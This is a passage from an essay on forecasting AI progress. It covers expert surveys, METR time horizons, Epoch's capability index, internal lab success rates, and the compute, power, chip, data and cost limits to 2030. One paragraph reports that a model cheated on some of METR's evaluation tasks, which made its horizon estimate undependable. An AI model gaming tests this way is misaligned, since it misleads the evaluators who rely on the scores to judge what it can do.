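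Six years later, AI Impacts put the same questions to a new sample, and the answers were far less accurate. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the 2022 respondents expected, eight of them outside the 90% intervals, and none arrived later. Some had already happened by the time of the survey. A program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected that in 2027. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which respondents had placed between four and ten years away.

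Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable. He cites Platt's Law, a half-serious rule that people always expect transformative AI in about 30 years. If someone says a task is "six years away" whenever they are asked, their 2016 answer can look prescient and their 2022 answer foolish, even though their understanding hasn't changed. The evidence partly fits this explanation. The predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later between the two surveys, and it would have moved six if respondents had repeated the same number of years. The forecast of 2054 for a famous mathematics problem, made in December 2024, fits Platt's Law almost perfectly.

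The 2016 forecasts were also less impressive than they looked in 2023, because Alexander could grade only milestones that had already happened or whose predicted dates had passed. Researchers in 2016 predicted that AI would produce a theorem worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and those in 2022 predicted 2037. AI had produced one by May 2026. The 2016 prediction was therefore 40 years too late, but Alexander could not have counted that error in 2023.

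The errors in researchers' 2016 forecasts differed by type of skill. Researchers were too pessimistic about language and code, and milestones such as transcribing speech, writing Python code and answering questions with no definite answer came earlier than they predicted. They were too optimistic about robots and quick reactions, and milestones such as folding laundry and playing several video games came later. Applying the same correction to every date would have made some of the forecasts worse.

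### From test scores to superhuman AI

The choice of questions explains part of the pattern. Researchers design new tests around problems that current AI fails, so scores start near the bottom and have much more room to rise than to fall. When scores were already high, forecasters tended to predict too much progress. Both AI Digest's respondents and *AI 2027* did so on SWE-bench Verified, where o3 had already reached about 72% by early 2025.

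Once AI has mastered a test, organisers replace it with a harder one. FrontierMath now has a set of open problems that no mathematician had solved when the organisers posed them. By autumn 2026, AI alone had solved five of the 49 and people working with AI had solved another five, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). The solved problems include one of the three that their proposers had graded as potential breakthroughs, but only two of the 18 graded as solid results. With 39 problems still unsolved, a forecaster would see far more left for AI to do on this set than on the older test, which it has almost completed.

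The same XPT participants who underestimated AI were too optimistic about green technology, so general timidity about technology does not explain the results. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts on the subject expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Most forecasters underestimated what AI could do and how much customers would pay for it, but they were right, as Todd acknowledges, that it would not have visibly changed economic growth or employment by late 2026.

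Many of the recent misses also share a cause. In early 2025, forecasters could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend and the older one. The faster trend held, so everyone who had hedged made forecasts that were too low for mathematics, programming and time horizons. A dozen such errors are closer to one large mistake than to a dozen independent ones. If the trend had faded, the same people would have looked too bold.

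For the next year or two, a forecaster can do well by extending a measured trend. Individual XPT participants failed to beat a simple formula that did only this, and even the group's combined forecast did not clearly beat it. For superhuman AI, nobody has a series of measurements that ends in "better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Forecasters have to judge how test scores relate to that point, and a good record of predicting test scores doesn't show that they have judged this correctly. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher scores than those with later dates and were slightly less accurate, though the difference in accuracy could easily be chance.

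A group whose forecasts were too slow on tests is not necessarily too slow on superhuman AI, and mechanically applying the same correction can give absurd results. Researchers overestimated how long AI would take to solve a famous mathematics problem by a factor of about 17. In 2023 they put HLMI 24 years away, and dividing that by 17 gives a date in early 2025, which has already passed.

Early success at one task does not necessarily bring HLMI closer, because HLMI requires machines to do every task. Suppose a researcher expected AI to master law in 2045, mathematics in 2054 and household repairs in 2060, and therefore expected HLMI in 2060. If AI masters mathematics in 2026 because it learns faster in general than the researcher thought, every date should move earlier. If it does so because a computer can check the answers in mathematics, only the mathematics date should move, and the HLMI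 forecast can stay at 2060.

Researchers' forecasts for the 2016 milestones were too slow for language and code but too bold for physical skills. The recent record is therefore a stronger reason to doubt late dates for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which does no physical work, than to doubt late dates for HLMI. It is weaker evidence about desk work that nobody has turned into a test, such as management. Revenue is the closest thing to a measure of usefulness outside the tests, and even the bold respondents to AI Digest's survey guessed only half the true figure.

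In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have said to wake them when AI solved a Millennium problem. He objects to people who now pick a new test each time AI passes the last one. Anyone who honestly used the Millennium test should now expect powerful AI sooner than they did before. But when people chose that test, most assumed that a machine capable of such mathematics could also do nearly everything else, and the AI of 2026 could not.

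Alexander warns against adjusting other people's forecasts for a bias they are only assumed to have. Each side easily sees the other's bias, and many forecasters have already tried to correct for their own. His warning is weaker now than when he wrote it, because the forecasting record since 2022 shows a measured error as well as a suspected one. It still applies to anyone who moves a date by decades based on test scores alone.

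The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, will affirm by then that AGI exists. In 2022, the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

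## Do test results show what AI can do in real work?

AI forecasters most often extend the trend in METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A horizon of 16 hours is easier to picture than a score of 82%, but people can easily mistake it for a description of what AI can do in an ordinary job. In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam compared such horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google and found that AI's horizon in the companies' own research was dozens of times shorter.

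### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score.

METR first pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. In the original study, they had up to eight hours per task, and some gave up or submitted wrong answers, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (√(1 × 4)), while the ordinary average is two and a half.

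METR then has an AI model attempt each task six times and checks the attempts for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half when t equals h. It is 80% when (t / h)^k equals 0.25, and the value of t that satisfies this is the 80% horizon.

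In May 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, k is about 0.85, and the curve gives the model a 91% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 32% chance of completing a 40-hour task.

These percentages are averages over many tasks, and a model often gets the same result each time it tries a particular task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who can recognise the tasks it always gets right can rely on it for those tasks much more than its average suggests.

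### How fast the horizon has grown

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | nearly 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
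| GPT-6 Astra | by September 2026 | about a working week |

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the doubling time fell from 210 days historically to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its test, with more long tasks. The new estimates implied growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days, up from about threefold a year before 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The essay forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 and gave much the same reason as Kokotajlo, that companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) so quickly.

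That slowdown had not appeared by 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's trend with a new set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the doubling time as about 3.6 months.

A forecaster can extend the trend by counting doublings. Starting from 16 hours, it takes 3.4 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours (log₂(167 ÷ 16)) and 7 to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. The table starts from Mythos Preview's results on 8 May 2026.

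| Length of task and success rate | Date if the horizon doubles every 105 days | Date if it doubles every 210 days |
|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% | April 2027 | April 2028 |
| Working year, 50% | May 2028 | May 2030 |
| Working month, 80% | January 2028 | August 2029 |
| Working year, 80% | January 2029 | September 2031 |

The projected date at which AI can do tasks that take a person a working year, with 80% success, shifts by more than two and a half years depending on the doubling time used. For early September, the faster trend gives 36 hours and the slower one gives 24. GPT-6 Astra's result is closer to the faster trend, but the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

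An error in the starting point would matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or four to eight months in the table. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take a typical professional.

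The trend is less certain to continue to such lengths. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect it to speed up, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should also manage several months. A reader replied that a junior programmer who can build a large feature in a few weeks still can't lead a million-line project for a year.

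The reply fits METR's definition of a task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. The parts of a long task depend on one another, as when each repair to a complicated system exposes a new fault. METR could hardly pay several professionals to spend a year each on the same such task, so a 2,000-hour horizon would have to rest largely on guesses about how long people take.

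Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans do not add equal difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Difficulty therefore rose much less from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

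The best models passed through that easy range before early 2025, so that range may explain some of the faster growth in 2024. Growth since then came on longer tasks where difficulty does rise with length, so the easy range can't explain it.

### Too few long tasks

When METR (2026) announced version 1.1 of its test, it already noted that the test had few tasks the latest models could not do. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If a model completes almost all the others, its 50% horizon depends on a few results.

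Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows how uncertain this makes the estimates. In January she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. For the longest tasks, METR often had to estimate the human time instead of measuring it. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

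Cheating makes the problem worse. In June METR could not give a dependable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The highest figure is about four and a half doublings above the lowest, so in an extrapolation that assumes a doubling every 105 days, switching between them would move every date by about 16 months.

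### One score from many benchmarks

Forecasters can avoid depending on a single set of tasks by using Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which draws on 37 benchmarks by Todd's count. The index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together. A model that scores 60% on a hard test can therefore rank above one that scores 90% on an easy test, even if the two models have no test in common.

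Epoch AI scores models relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it set at 130, so the scores have no meaning by themselves. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. GPT-6 Astra led because of a record 170 in mathematics. On software engineering alone it scored 164, three points behind Fable 5.1, so someone who wants to know how soon AI will automate coding may learn more from the software score.

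Epoch AI thinks the index began to rise faster in early 2024, when, as Todd recalls, people were saying that training larger models had stopped bringing much improvement. METR's horizon began to grow faster at about the same time. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent measures, because both give a lot of weight to programming and consist largely of problems with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best. Cotra reports that Anthropic's own version of the index later showed the company's progress speeding up again.

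A high ECI score does not yet mean that a model can do an employee's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI's work is mostly research and writing, so the results are weak evidence about other professions. Pass-or-fail grading also hides progress, because a report with one serious error and a useless report both fail.

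### The view from inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can see how often their agents succeed at the work researchers actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents, working without help, completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May, so METR's curve would predict about 80% success on tasks of this length. Five months later, OpenAI's agents succeeded at little more than half that rate. Their 50% horizon was probably between two and three hours, compared with about a working week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks.

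Success also varied widely between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Programming is supposed to be AI's strength because a computer can check the results, so a lack of checkable answers can't be the only obstacle. Code that serves a model to millions of people has to fit into a large existing system and run fast without failing, which testing the code on its own may not measure.

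In its September post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI had defined its "research intern" as a system for well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. The two posts are compatible, because an agent can complete some tasks that take days and still fail at half of those that take a few hours. But a reader who saw only the September post would probably expect a much more reliable system than the November figures show.

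In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used OpenAI's data and similar figures for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to estimate 80% horizons for real research work. He compared them with METR-style horizons that he calculated from ECI scores.

| METR-style horizon at 80% success | Times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon | Times longer than Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the same models | 33 | 41 |
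| Estimate for the best model on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

The 26.7-hour estimate implies that the internal horizons were only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The ratios for the same models are more believable than 133 and 177. METR's highest 80% horizon in May was 3.1 hours, and doubling every 105 days would have raised it to just under seven hours by September. Naam's 26.7 hours is about four times that. The ratio of seven hours to OpenAI's 12 minutes is about 35, close to Naam's lower ratio.

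### Whether the two measures are comparable

METR and the companies both describe tasks by how long they take a person, but they may be referring to different kinds of people. METR times professionals who are new to the project, so its two-hour task is closer to what a newly hired programmer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the code might need 30 minutes. If OpenAI bases its estimates on experienced staff, its two-hour tasks are harder than METR's, and this difference explains part of Naam's gap.

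Tests and real work also have different standards of success. METR's automatic scoring checks whether an answer passes a fixed test, while a researcher or employer needs work that is good enough to use. AI did substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring, and it also did worse on messier tasks. In March 2026 METR concluded that the maintainers of real software projects would reject many AI-written repairs that pass the tests in SWE-bench.

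Some research tasks are impossible, such as reproducing a result that was a mistake. Naam lists this among the objections he answers. Impossible tasks could greatly lower an 80% horizon. Suppose that 15% of three-hour tasks are impossible and AI completes 90% of the others. Its overall success rate is 76.5% (0.85 × 0.9), so its 80% horizon is less than three hours. A 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible tasks. At 50%, the gap is roughly 13 to 20 times, which is smaller than Naam's but still large.

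Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam can't test this properly, because Anthropic has not published comparable data. He also criticises Anthropic for making METR redact the strongest evidence in METR's report on how much AI speeds up the company's work. The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 rely heavily on that report, so comparable data is missing for the company that matters most to them.

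A constant gap between test results and real work would delay the extrapolated dates without changing the pace of progress. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 17 months at one doubling every 105 days and almost three years at one every 210 days. Such a delay would rule out many forecasts for 2027, but AI could still automate a great deal of research by the early 2030s.

Naam's more important claim is therefore that the gap is growing. He found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would suggest. If that continues, the delay will get longer every year.

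Four months is a short time to base that conclusion on. Between March and October, the odds that OpenAI's agents would complete a two-to-four-hour task rose quickly, from 0.30 to 0.85. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents. As the agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length, and success would then rise more slowly than ability. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to test its old and new models on the same sample of real tasks.

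### AI's effect on experienced programmers

METR has also tested whether AI helps people with their own work. In a 2025 trial, it randomly decided whether experienced open-source programmers could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*.

The best models of early 2025 could complete about half of METR's tasks that took people between 50 minutes and two hours, yet they slowed these programmers down. An expert who knows the code well has less to gain from AI than a newcomer, and loses time checking and correcting its work.

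Todd notes that METR's study also found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI improved their productivity. This is a reason to doubt forecasts that use workers' own estimates of their speed-up. The AI Futures Project uses such estimates in one of its methods for predicting when SAR will arrive.

The 2025 result no longer describes current AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers the follow-up, in which newer models appeared to speed programmers up. The uplift figures of 1.04 to 1.2 that Kokotajlo considered came from this follow-up. These figures are probably too low, partly because some programmers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

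Programmers had also begun to run several AI agents at once, which makes time per task a poor measure of productivity. Someone supervising four agents might take twice as long on each task and still finish twice as much work in a day. METR now considers this trial design unreliable and has been trying other methods, such as automatically analysing records of what coding agents do. The most rigorous evidence about real work has therefore become harder to collect.

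### Tasks that need judgement

Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks to METR's test in November, including two that require the kind of judgement AI researchers use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the results. METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

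These are only two tasks, and how bad the first result is depends on how often METR's own researchers come up with a useful design. P-Zero Research's more favourable results for Opus 5 came from questions with checkable answers. AI may therefore be good at predicting which of several proposed experiments will work but poor at proposing one worth running.

A SAR would have to do both. If METR's staff adopted evaluations designed by AI, that would be better evidence that a SAR was near than another doubling of the time horizon on tasks a computer can score.

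## Can computing power, data and investment keep growing to 2030?

Extending a trend in test scores to 2030 assumes that whatever drove the trend will keep growing. The largest driver is training compute. It has grown about fivefold a year for the leading language models since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Four more years at that rate would make training runs about 625 times as large, and companies would need enough chips, electricity, data and money for them.

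### Scaling laws and the sources of progress

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's errors in guessing the next word of a text will fall as its developer uses more compute. Some errors are unavoidable because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. Researchers fit the formula to small training runs and use it to plan large ones.

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of a model's avoidable errors. A model that makes 100 such errors would make 70 with ten times as much compute, 49 with 100 times and 34 with 1,000 times. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and removes fewer errors. Steady progress from adding compute therefore requires compute to multiply every year.

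The developer also has to divide the compute between a larger model and more training data. Under DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law, both should grow in proportion. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) reports that the largest known training sets at the time held about 15 trillion tokens, and that the indexed web held roughly 30 times as much text. Training on all of it would call for a model 30 times larger, and so for 900 times the compute (30 × 30).

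More compute does not guarantee a better model. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not clearly better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Most of the growth in compute comes from spending. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance as it did a year earlier, so compute has grown roughly fivefold a year (3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2). Better algorithms also increase effective compute. If they improve 2.5-fold a year, the figure Bengio and colleagues gave in *Science*, compute accounts for about 64% of that increase on a logarithmic scale and algorithms for 36%.

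The contributions of compute and algorithms are hard to separate, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Algorithms also improve in jumps. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes a jump that began around September 2024 with reasoning models. Before then, a company might have spent $200 million on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and $2 million on post-training, which teaches it to do tasks. With the new post-training methods, the company could have reached the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks.

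### Forecasts based on the brain

The oldest compute-based forecasts use the human brain to estimate how much compute human-level AI needs. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers and the brain and predicted AGI in 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Shane Legg and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made similar comparisons around 2000 and predicted AGI in the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record, although Moravec's first date was wrong and the others have not yet arrived.

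In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train and run a brain-like system. She based her training estimates on several "biological anchors", which gave very different answers. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a person's first 30 years or so (a billion seconds) take about 10²⁴ operations. Repeating the whole of evolution would take about 10⁴¹. Cotra gave most weight to figures between these, based on how much training a neural network of roughly the brain's size might need. She then projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to estimate when a company could afford each amount. Her median date was 2050.

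In August 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she now counted an AI as transformative if it could greatly speed up research, even if it could not do everything. The lowest anchor, the lifetime estimate, also became hard to believe. GPT-4's training took about 20 times as many operations as that estimate, yet it was well short of an educated adult at many tasks.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, also from Open Philanthropy, kept the brain-based estimate but also accounted for AI helping to develop itself. Davidson divided research on AI software and chips into many tasks, then estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. In the model, each task that AI takes over speeds up the research, so AI can take over the remaining tasks sooner.

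Davidson's model gave 2040 with his own settings. Compute and algorithms then grew faster than he had assumed, and the AI Futures Project reports that with up-to-date figures the model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model by Epoch AI, gives 2034. Faster growth in the inputs brought the date in Davidson's model forward by about a decade, so slower growth could push it back.

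### Have training runs grown 100 times?

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2023 that companies could afford training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. If training runs grow fivefold a year, they will be 100 times larger after 2.9 years and 1,000 times larger after 4.3. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold for the yearly growth rate, which makes the ranges 2.6 to 3.3 years and 3.9 to 5.0 years. Counting from October 2023, the central estimates are late summer 2026 and early 2028.

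The largest runs of 2026 fell somewhat short of the first mark. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, quotes a New York Times estimate of nearly 10²⁷ operations for GPT-6 Astra, about 50 times GPT-4's total. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that Anthropic's Mythos 5 probably used 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, or 65 times GPT-4's total. A 50-fold increase between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and September 2026 is growth of about threefold a year, well below the long-run trend.

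Companies rarely publish how much computation they use to train their models, so outsiders estimate it from the hardware. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* starts with 300 megawatts of power, enough for about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which can together perform 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at 40% of full speed for three months, they would perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. Using twice as many chips or training for six months would double that figure, so these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

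Larger training runs are already possible. The biggest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equal to 1.5 million H100s. On the commenter's assumptions, if one company used all of it for a single model, it could perform about 10²⁸ operations in three months, 500 times GPT-4's total. Meta's Hyperion, expected to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, could pass 1,000 times GPT-4's total. Nesov expects a run of about 2 × 10²⁸ operations in 2028, or about 1,000 times GPT-4's total. The upper end of the 2023 claim therefore looks attainable about five years after the paper appeared.

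### Four limits, as Epoch AI saw them in 2024

In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each possible obstacle would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, in operations | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 500 to 15,000 times |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
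| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Delays inside the hardware | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million times |

The last limit, which exists because each training step has to finish before the next can begin, is too distant to matter this decade. Taking all the limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times as many operations as GPT-4's training used, and GPT-4's used roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-2's. To reach that scale by the end of 2030, companies would need to increase training computation about 3.5-fold a year from the level of GPT-6 Astra.

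Epoch AI left open whether companies would choose to pay for such a run, so money is a further limit.

### Power

Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first. Its estimate started with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips using 27 megawatts in total. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 5,000 times larger. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, less precise arithmetic by two and longer training by three. The run would therefore need about 6 gigawatts (27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ 24). Epoch AI thought the best-supplied American company could obtain about 8 gigawatts by 2030.

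Companies have added power faster than that. OpenAI grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and internally forecasts low double digits for 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts that year and still uses about half its compute to serve customers, it would have 6 gigawatts for research and training about three years early.

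Much of the new supply comes from gas. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants that would supply American data centres directly, and another 200 gigawatts of new fossil-fuel plants for the grid. Developers will not finish all of them, but even a tenth of the 177 gigawatts would be more than twice what Epoch AI thought one company could obtain. Plants built beside the data centres they supply also avoid some of the worst delays Epoch AI identified in 2024, when a new transmission line took about ten years and a new power plant waited five years on average for a grid connection.

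Local opposition is a newer obstacle. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. The measures restrict construction in particular places, so developers can still look elsewhere, but they may lose time, and a gigawatt-scale data centre already takes about two years to build. Delays would affect 2029 and 2030 more than 2027, because most of the sites that companies will use that year are under construction.

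### Chips and memory

In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company could obtain a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to reach about 100 million for the company to do the run. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. The computing power of the chips they sell each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows as quickly, it will reach 100 million in late 2027.

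The two bottlenecks in 2024 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip, and the packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Manufacturers increased the supply of this memory partly by making less of other kinds, and by December 2026 the resulting shortage had reached consumers. According to Android Authority, the market researcher IDC estimated that AI orders and supply agreements took about half of available memory capacity, and expected the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026.

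AI companies have coped so far by outbidding phone and computer makers for memory. They can't do this indefinitely, because once they use half of all memory capacity, taking the rest would only double their supply, and further growth would depend on new factories.

Rental prices for AI chips also point to scarcity. They had historically fallen about 30% a year, but in early 2026 they rose 30% in four months, according to Todd. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarises a finding that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Customers therefore compete with researchers for chips, although customers' payments also help to buy more.

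### Data

Companies would use up the text on the web in about five years at the fourfold growth in training compute that Epoch AI assumed in 2024. Images, video and audio could plausibly triple the supply of data, and text written by AI could add more. Nesov expects the shortage to begin sooner. He thinks the largest models of 2026 had enough data, but that those of 2028 will have less than a quarter of what they could use and those of 2031 about a fifteenth. Developers can train on the same text several times, but each repetition helps less.

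Post-training gave companies another way to improve their models. Until 2024 it used about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training, so companies could increase it enormously without spending much more. Epoch AI cites one estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to matching it in eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would roughly double total training compute at first, and soon almost triple it. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore thought that growth at the current rate could not last much more than another year.

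This shift explains why training runs grew only threefold per year after GPT-4 while test scores rose faster. It also means some recent progress came from inexpensive gains that companies can make only once. Kokotajlo and others expected a slowdown in 2026 for this reason, but it had not appeared by November. Larger pre-training runs may have sustained progress instead, as Epoch AI had predicted for GPT-6.

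Reinforcement learning has its own data problem because it needs practice tasks with checkable results. These are much harder to create for management or law than for programming, so running out of readily available text may slow progress in those fields more than in AI research.

### Money

Spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy. It already takes most of the large cloud companies' operating profits, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by the end of the year it is on course to exceed the cash they bring in. The companies will then have to borrow or find new investors to keep increasing their spending.

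AI developers' own revenue is growing fast enough to attract that money. Todd estimates that leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI concluded in a case study of the company that financing was unlikely to be the first limit on its growth. Parekh puts the compute bill in Anthropic's draft share prospectus at $750 billion, almost 19 years of spending at the third-quarter rate, so the company must be counting on far higher revenue.

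A rough calculation suggests that developers will have enough money to keep scaling up training until about 2030. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and cost around $500 million. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 400 times larger. If a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, it will buy about six times as much by early 2030, and the run would cost about $33 billion. Anthropic already spends more than that on compute in a year, though developers use most of their compute for experiments and serving customers.

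The same trend soon becomes unaffordable. If costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, the largest training run in 2033 would cost about $1.4 trillion, more than the whole industry now invests in a year. Growth could end much earlier if investors lose confidence, as Marcus expects.

### Does the chance of superhuman AI peak before 2030?

Training compute has grown faster than the world's supply of chips because leading developers have trained models for longer and taken a larger share of that supply, and neither trend can continue indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that longer training has contributed about a third of the growth since 2018. It thinks this contribution could stop after 2027, because a company that trains one model for too long misses out on better methods. Without this contribution, fivefold growth would fall to about threefold (5^⅔ = 2.9).

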